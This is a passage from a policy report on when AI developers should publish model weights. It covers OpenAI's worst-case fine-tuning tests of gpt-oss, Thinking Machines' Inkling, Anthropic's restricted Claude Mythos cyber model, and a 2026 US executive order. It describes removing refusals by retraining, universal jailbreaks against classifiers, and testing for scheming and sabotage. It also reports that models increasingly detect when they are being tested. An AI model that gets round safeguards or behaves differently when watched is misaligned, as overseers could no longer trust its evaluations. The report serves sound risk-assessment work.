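Its answer was that early restrictions also do harm, and that the harm is more certain than the benefits. A ban would immediately cut off some research and competition, and would leave less evidence about whether it was needed. The benefits would depend on the danger being real and on foreign developers not publishing weights anyway, neither of which was certain. Two years later, the balance was still debatable. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

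A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that restricting a class of models would lose 1 unit of benefit. The models have a 2 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a restriction would prevent 30 per cent of that harm. The restriction would prevent 0.6 units of expected harm, so it is not worthwhile. If tests then raise the estimated chance of harm to 20 per cent, it would prevent 6 units and become worthwhile. But if someone has already published the weights, a restriction might prevent only 1 per cent of the harm, or 0.2 units, and would no longer be worthwhile.

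Waiting therefore makes sense only if the warning comes before an equivalent open model is released. Closed models can provide that warning, as NTIA hoped, but officials need time to act on it. If they take three months to test a closed model and six to agree on a response, a one-year gap between the closed and open releases is long enough, but a six-month gap is not. Setting the thresholds in advance would help officials agree on a response sooner. The order of June 2026 showed that Commerce could act quickly against a closed model, but a ban on publication would also face the free-speech objections that commenters had raised with NTIA.

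The objection applies less to the EU's trigger, because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before the model exists. But computing is an imprecise measure of danger, so the threshold catches large models that may be harmless and misses efficient ones such as DeepSeek-V3. NTIA's approach would have measured danger more directly, but it required the government to keep monitoring models and to have decided what evidence would justify restrictions. After January 2025 the United States had some of the testing but none of NTIA's thresholds, so the timing of any restriction depended on which event first alarmed officials.

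## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing a model before its weights are published

With no US thresholds in force, US developers chose which tests a model had to pass before they published its weights. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers ran an adversarial fine-tuning test, in which they retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result. Thinking Machines ran a narrower version of this test on its Inkling model in 2026, then proposed releasing stronger models in stages.

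### Two delays

gpt-oss was OpenAI's first language model with public weights since GPT-2. The company had planned to release it in June 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reported that chief executive Sam Altman put it off because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", with no mention of safety. In July, a week before the new date, Altman postponed it again, this time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Gizmodo (2025) quoted the reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." A colleague, Aidan Clark, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), saying that this model "can't be deprecated", as OpenAI does with old hosted models.

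The second delay lasted less than four weeks. On 5 August OpenAI published two models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under a licence that permits almost any use.

### How OpenAI tested the model

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates are the wrong measure, because an attacker can change the model after downloading it. The team, all from OpenAI, wanted to know the most a capable attacker could get out of gpt-oss.

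OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests. They then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best methods, and kept the resulting weights private. They left out AI self-improvement, the third severe risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that a little extra training would not change this.

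OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, calls a dangerous level of ability "High". In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so biology seemed the area where gpt-oss was most likely to reach that level.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted one. They did not retrain the Chinese models, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison.

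### Results in biology

The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss scored on four tests. The expert scores come from people with doctorates and laboratory experience, except the first, which is approximate.

| Test | Expert score (per cent) | gpt-oss against experts | gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | 20 | Above | No clear difference |
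| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 63 for a strong individual, 80 for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54 | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4 | Below | Clearly above all three |

The retrained model had extensive knowledge but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. o3 scored higher on three of the four tests. On the fourth, which covered laboratory know-how, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored one point higher, but they had tested a near-final version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the released version, reports a higher score for o3 on that test too.

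SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues therefore accepted that the release might add a small amount of dangerous biological capability to what was already freely available.

The baseline also changed during testing, which began with OpenAI comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI concluded that because of them gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

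### Results in cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity version, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. They tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not seen and on breaking into five simulated computer networks.

The extra training made little difference. Any gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and the model scored 3 points below o3. Neither model broke into any of the networks without help. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. It also rarely made good use of the web. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking.

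An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before reaching that number.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that the model's absolute risk was acceptable because it was generally no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High, and that its marginal risk was small because some open model was already close to it on most biology tests. The results contributed to the decision to publish, but OpenAI also considered who might attack and what safeguards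 were available.

OpenAI therefore combined two of the rules for unclear evidence. It used *withhold unless safety is shown* to keep danger below a fixed level, and *compare with what is already available* for models below that level. Wallace and colleagues wanted the fixed level because comparison alone lets total risk climb slowly. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

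### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of hazardous biology by filtering such material out of the training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. Once neither model refused, they scored about the same on biology, so the cuts had no substantial effect.

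This does not necessarily contradict the tenfold advantage over later defences that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for data filtering. That figure describes how well a filtered model withstands hostile retraining, whereas OpenAI compared how much the model knew to begin with. Halving a dataset also leaves the model half of the material to learn from. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge.

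Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering did not harm performance on unrelated tasks. They add that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which ability, so developers cannot be sure what to remove. Developers might also confine dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

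Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests why filtering might work for biology in particular. Much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which materials and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents. A model trained without those documents may lack the knowledge and still reason well, though a capable model might work out the missing facts for itself. Filtering looks less promising against hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming skill.

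### Inkling's tests

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), anyone could download the weights or fine-tune the model on the company's service, Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had tested the model. The company released Inkling-Small on 30 July.

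In its own tests, the company checked the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and whether they could use it. It also tried a wide range of other harmful requests, including some in which the model could operate software tools. To test whether the models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that looked similar, it mixed the two in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

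Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allowed, and any safeguards they examined were not meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

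Thinking Machines also made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests, and repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to other open models. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, but Thinking Machines does not describe any such training. Its test therefore covers attackers who only remove the refusals better than it covers those who also train the model in new skills. The difference may be modest, since most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing.

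Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. This is plausible, because stronger open models were available. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent and the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7. But the two model cards include no scores for the weapons and hacking tests, so outsiders cannot see how close the results were. The safety scores in the cards mostly show how the released models respond to harmful prompts, which Wallace and colleagues had found to be inadequate evidence.

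Thinking Machines mainly compared Inkling with other open models, rather than measuring it against a fixed level of danger as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also asked whether Inkling's audio and image abilities, or the ease of adapting and running it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Ease of use can change quickly. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) shows that the smaller model's most compact version runs on one high-end graphics processor, while Inkling needs four. The smaller model also scored slightly higher than Inkling on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard programming test, with 80.2 per cent against 77.6.

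### A path in stages

Thinking Machines published its proposal for staged release at the end of July, after both sets of weights were public. The proposal covers later models that are closer to the limits of what AI can do. At each stage, the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The table lists the stages and what the company should learn from each.

| Stage | Who gets access | What the stage should teach |
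|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted use | Trusted defenders | Which weaknesses the model can find, so that defenders can fix them first |
| Monitored general use | The public | What kinds of misuse may appear once controls are gone |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders at first | How to adapt the model to detect and block attacks |
| White-box access | Vetted safety researchers | How safeguards fail, and how capable the model could become |
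| Public weights | Everyone | Lessons for the next release |

The company's example of the first stage is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, argues that this kind of access offers most of the benefits of openness. It admits that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, though not as bad as public weights would allow. As an example of defensive use, it cites the winners of a US government cybersecurity competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

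Researchers used white-box access (access to a model's internal workings) on earlier open models to discover how shallow refusal training is. Thinking Machines leaves open whether vetted researchers would download the weights or study them on its servers. Letting them download the weights would carry the same risk of a leak that Meta took with LLaMA.

The stages need not follow a fixed order or end in publication. The company would widen access only if it had learned enough about the model and if society's defences were ready. It recognises that defenders need access to prepare, but that every expansion also adds people who might misuse the model. It would also have to move through the stages quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant.

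The monitored stages may not reveal much about how people will use the model once its weights are published. People who know that a company can see their requests have reason to hide their intentions or wait for the weights. Monitoring can reveal common forms of misuse, but a skilled attacker may never appear in the records.

The plan also lacks a rule for moving from one stage to the next. The company acknowledges it has not settled what evidence would justify a move, how to treat uncertainty, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, it can decide for itself what "the evidence supports". It promised a more detailed framework covering tests, access criteria and stop conditions. There was no sign of it by the end of August 2026, and Tse and colleagues, writing in November, still cited the July proposal.

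### Two frameworks for deciding

Two other proposals address when a developer should restrict access. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels proposed a system of tiers. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones.

Under the Brussels proposal, most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Other users could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights out of reach. Sandbox access would carry less risk of leaks than vetted downloads. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

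The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A green model's risk would remain acceptable even after hostile retraining, so its developer may publish the weights. The developer should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from red to yellow without changing, if defences improved.

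Tse and colleagues would also set a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a hosted one. One reason is that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, which people with no special skill can then download. The fact that most users could not retrain a large model themselves therefore offers little protection.

The proposals differ mainly in who sets the standard. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and developers would follow these before any release. Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer, which would combine the four factors in an overall judgment. They want outside audits for open models more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter checks for weaker models. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, develops open models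 itself, and the framework uses the release of its GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

The framework also leaves out loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human oversight, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. Thinking Machines did have Apollo Research test for loss of control.

Both proposals put the burden of proof on the developer once a model approaches the dangerous range. Neither gives a numerical threshold of its own, and no developer has to follow them.

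### Later capability

A pre-release test measures what testers can get a model to do at the time. OpenAI called its cybersecurity scores likely lower bounds, since better tools or methods could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues listed further limits, including small training sets, simple software tools and tests that only stand in for real attacks. Tse and colleagues add that the newest models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

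The result also depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. Zhang found that developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers, and proposed that they specify an attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. OpenAI did describe its attacker, but this also limited what the test could show. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. Others could then misuse the improved model, but OpenAI had excluded this possibility from the review.

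A developer can allow for later gains by requiring a margin of safety. Suppose a score of 60 on some test indicates danger, a retrained model scores 50, and better tools add 3 points every six months. The model would score 59 after 18 months and 62 after two years. To keep it below 60 for three years, the developer would have to require a score below 42 at release. Real progress is less regular, so nobody knows the right margin in advance.

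On the other hand, stronger open-weight models soon follow a published one. gpt-oss-120b scored 62 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified in August 2025, and less than a year later the open-weight Inkling-Small scored 80 per cent. An attacker in 2026 would have had little reason to spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss. This limits the damage from underestimating one model, but it does not help if developers underestimate every new model in the same way.

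### Developers judging their own releases

OpenAI let outsiders examine its method. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Some of the resulting changes made the test harder to pass. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss had been weakest, and created a new test from unpublished procedures. It also replaced a version of an existing test, ProtocolQA, that had overstated what models could do.

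However, the reviewers did not decide whether gpt-oss was safe to publish. OpenAI asked METR for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the merits of releasing the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

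METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, so whether a model counted as High might depend largely on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it made an overall judgment. OpenAI later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check much of the testing, but not how OpenAI got from the scores to its verdict. METR hoped that OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future.

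One company's precautions do not protect against a model that another company releases without them. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic had warned of potentially high weapons risks from Claude Opus 4, a closed model, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the two companies did not use a common test that could have shown whether it was.

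It is also unclear how far such tests bind the companies that run them, because neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines has shown what it would do if a model it wanted to publish failed. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to finish its safety work, which set back its plans, and Thinking Machines waited to release Inkling-Small, but all of these tests ended with a favourable result and public weights.

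## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 executive order: vetted access before general release

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was alarmed by the results of its own tests. OpenAI and Thinking Machines had not had to do this. The model was closed, so Anthropic was deciding who could use it on the company's servers, and publishing the weights was never an option. It first gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software, and nine weeks later it made a successor with safeguards available to the public. A week before that public release, President Trump signed an executive order that offered developers a similar sequence, with government officials getting access first.

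### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits for them. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

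Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, the test left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

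Outside testers found similar strengths and some limits. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. But the simulated networks had no active defenders. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way to escape a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox.

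Outsiders could not check most of the claims in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would later let it prove it had possessed a given document on that date. It reported that contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. In May, reviewers checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 per cent as real but only 62 per cent as high or critical. The two samples may not be comparable, but the April figure probably made the ratings look more reliable than they were.

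Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make it better at repairing software. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. This supports Thinking Machines' doubt that developers can keep a model from learning to hack by filtering its training data.

### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic chose to withhold the model because of a danger it saw. A footnote in the *System Card* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on severe risks, did not require this. Anthropic had rated catastrophic risks as low under that policy.

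Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into usable tools and combine those tools into complete attacks. A complete attack saves an intruder most of the skilled work, whereas finding a flaw can help a defender repair it.

Anthropic expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers. It cited the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzing became a standard way to find bugs before release. During the transition, though, attackers might gain more than defenders if developers released the models carelessly. Giving defenders the model first was meant to shorten the transition.

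For general access, then, Anthropic adopted a form of *withhold unless safety is shown*. It already considered the model dangerous and still had to show that the safeguards around it would work. OpenAI, by contrast, had waited for evidence that gpt-oss itself was harmless.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its early-access arrangement Project Glasswing. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

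The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own code and open-source software or testing their defences with simulated attacks. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

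Anthropic monitored how partners used the model, from plainly prohibited work such as writing computer worms to ordinary searches for flaws. But it did not block any of these requests automatically, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Protection against misuse came mainly from choosing users carefully.

Anthropic published the report after 45 days, in a 22 May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these flaws among 2,000 bugs in its main systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

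Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how far the serious flaws had got by 22 May.

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Rated so by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows do not form a strict sequence, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Still, people had examined only 28 per cent of the serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 14 per cent of those reported to them. Anthropic said so few had been patched because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, some had probably made repairs without announcing them, and many were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic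 to send reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities through a separate product. This suggests that having enough people to make repairs mattered at least as much as having the strongest model. It does not show that the weaker model was the better tool, because the figure covers flaws of every severity and the repairs did not depend on volunteers.

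On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

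### One model, two sets of users

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, and said both were the same underlying model. For Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any requests they flag. For Mythos, Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the cybersecurity safeguards in place but the biological ones removed.

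The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. A hospital using the strongest public model therefore had less privacy than it could have had with open weights.

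On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough. Its evidence included more than 1,000 hours in which outsiders competing for rewards failed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It did not say what result would have been good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had passed a fixed test or the company had changed its judgment.

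The arrangement survived a US government order that suspended both models three days after their launch. In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities through security products, which lets more people benefit from the model without becoming vetted users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who can write to the model directly can try to steer it towards an attack, whereas someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

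In October Anthropic replaced selection by invitation with applications for three levels of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
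| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | The riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

An independent researcher can reach the first level with a passport or other photo ID and, if asked, a live photograph. The second level requires background checks, strong login security and proof of professional work, such as certificates or a record of reported flaws. Glasswing members move to the third. At every level Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and it may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

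Anthropic kept the pairing for version 5.2, released on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, available to everyone as Fable and to approved organisations as Mythos. By then, the restriction depended more on the safeguards than on the model's name. In a cybersecurity test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the general public, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted version, scored 61.7 per cent.

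### OpenAI's vetted access

In May 2026 OpenAI was also giving vetted defenders broader access, but to a model, GPT-5.5, that the public could already use under ordinary restrictions. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is based on identity and trust. Approved users get fewer refusals in authorised security work, though OpenAI still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused far fewer requests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI limited it to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure and that it performed roughly as well as Mythos in tests of cyberattacks. If so, Anthropic had a serious rival within about a month of announcing Mythos Preview. Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI also restricted access, but it now depended on two companies' decisions instead of one.

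Vetted access can also fail through a partner's supplier. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reports that someone had used Mythos Preview without permission through an outside vendor's systems, but gives few details. Even if the reports are right, the damage would be easier to contain than after the LLaMA leak because Anthropic could close the account, though an intruder could still keep any exploits the model had already written.

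### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but refused hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, reportedly down from 90 in a May draft. That reduction would fit BGR's description of the final order as scaled back. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final order nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, makes a similar comparison, so the 90-day figure may come from an earlier version.

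Section 3 of the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the provisions on new models. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

Under section 3(a), the tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Unlike the training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2025 export rule, this one depends on what a model can do, much as NTIA had recommended. But NTIA wanted indicators for many kinds of harm, and these tests cover only cyber capabilities,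 so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The tests are classified, so the public cannot check the threshold, though officials may share results with developers and researchers.

Under Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered by the framework. They can also give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, under rules that protect the developers' secrets, and work with the government to choose those partners. None of these steps allows officials to stop a release after the 30 days, and the order sets no minimum period between partner access and general release.

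The length of the government's review window would have mattered for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February. If officials had taken 30 days from then to review it before anyone outside the company received it, partners could have started on 26 March. A 90-day review would have delayed them until 25 May. In fact, Anthropic reported on 22 May that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Officials could avoid some of this delay by testing a model while it is still in training. Otherwise, a longer review leaves less time for the defenders whom early access is meant to help.

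Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Because this covers publishing, the government cannot use section 3 to require permission before a developer posts an open-weight model online. However, the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the government used one of them ten days later to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company could therefore follow the voluntary process and still face a compulsory order from another part of the government.

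Other sections of the order deal with defence more directly. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and prioritise patches. Glasswing had exposed a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and the clearinghouse addresses that shortage. Homeland Security was to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Justice Department was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

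The order mostly invited other companies to do what Anthropic had done in April, and added a role for the NSA. Because developers could decline, the default for releasing a model in the United States remained *publish unless danger is shown*. The order did not specify what would happen if the NSA found a model dangerous and its developer released it anyway.

### Where these stages end

GPT-2's staged release ended with published weights, and Thinking Machines proposed that staged release of its future models could end the same way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes end in general hosted use. The order refers to publication only in its licensing clause and includes no step at which a covered model's weights become public. The framework that followed in August apparently left out open-weight models.

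Anthropic cannot simply publish the weights as a last step. In the company's judgment, Fable is safe enough for the public only because of its classifiers, and anyone with the weights could switch those off. Publishing Fable would therefore mean publishing Mythos, for attackers as well as defenders, unless Anthropic first found a way to remove the model's hacking ability. Since that ability came from general programming skill, removing it might ruin the model for ordinary work.

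Anthropic can tighten a classifier or move a customer to a lower level of access at any stage, so an organisation that builds its defences around Mythos depends on Anthropic's continued approval. At the highest level of access, it also needs continued approval from the US government.

### A head start, and who gets it

The argument for giving selected defenders access first is that their fixes also protect other people. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so 50 well-chosen organisations can protect far more users than 50 chosen at random. Releasing Mythos to everyone on the same day would have been more equal, but it would have given attackers a tool for finding flaws before anyone had time to fix them.

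However, this benefit depends on completed repairs, and the figures from May are discouraging. A patch also protects only those who install it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that developers had fixed but many users had not, so each new patch can help attackers target machines that don't yet have it. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If repairs take longer than that, many of the flaws that early users found will still be unfixed when attackers can find them too.

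The objection to vetted access is that private companies, and increasingly officials, decide whose systems to protect first. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the world's richest companies and sell its models through their cloud services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. The reason may have been security, since a list of critical organisations searching for flaws would interest attackers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from asking why one hospital supplier got access and its competitor did not.

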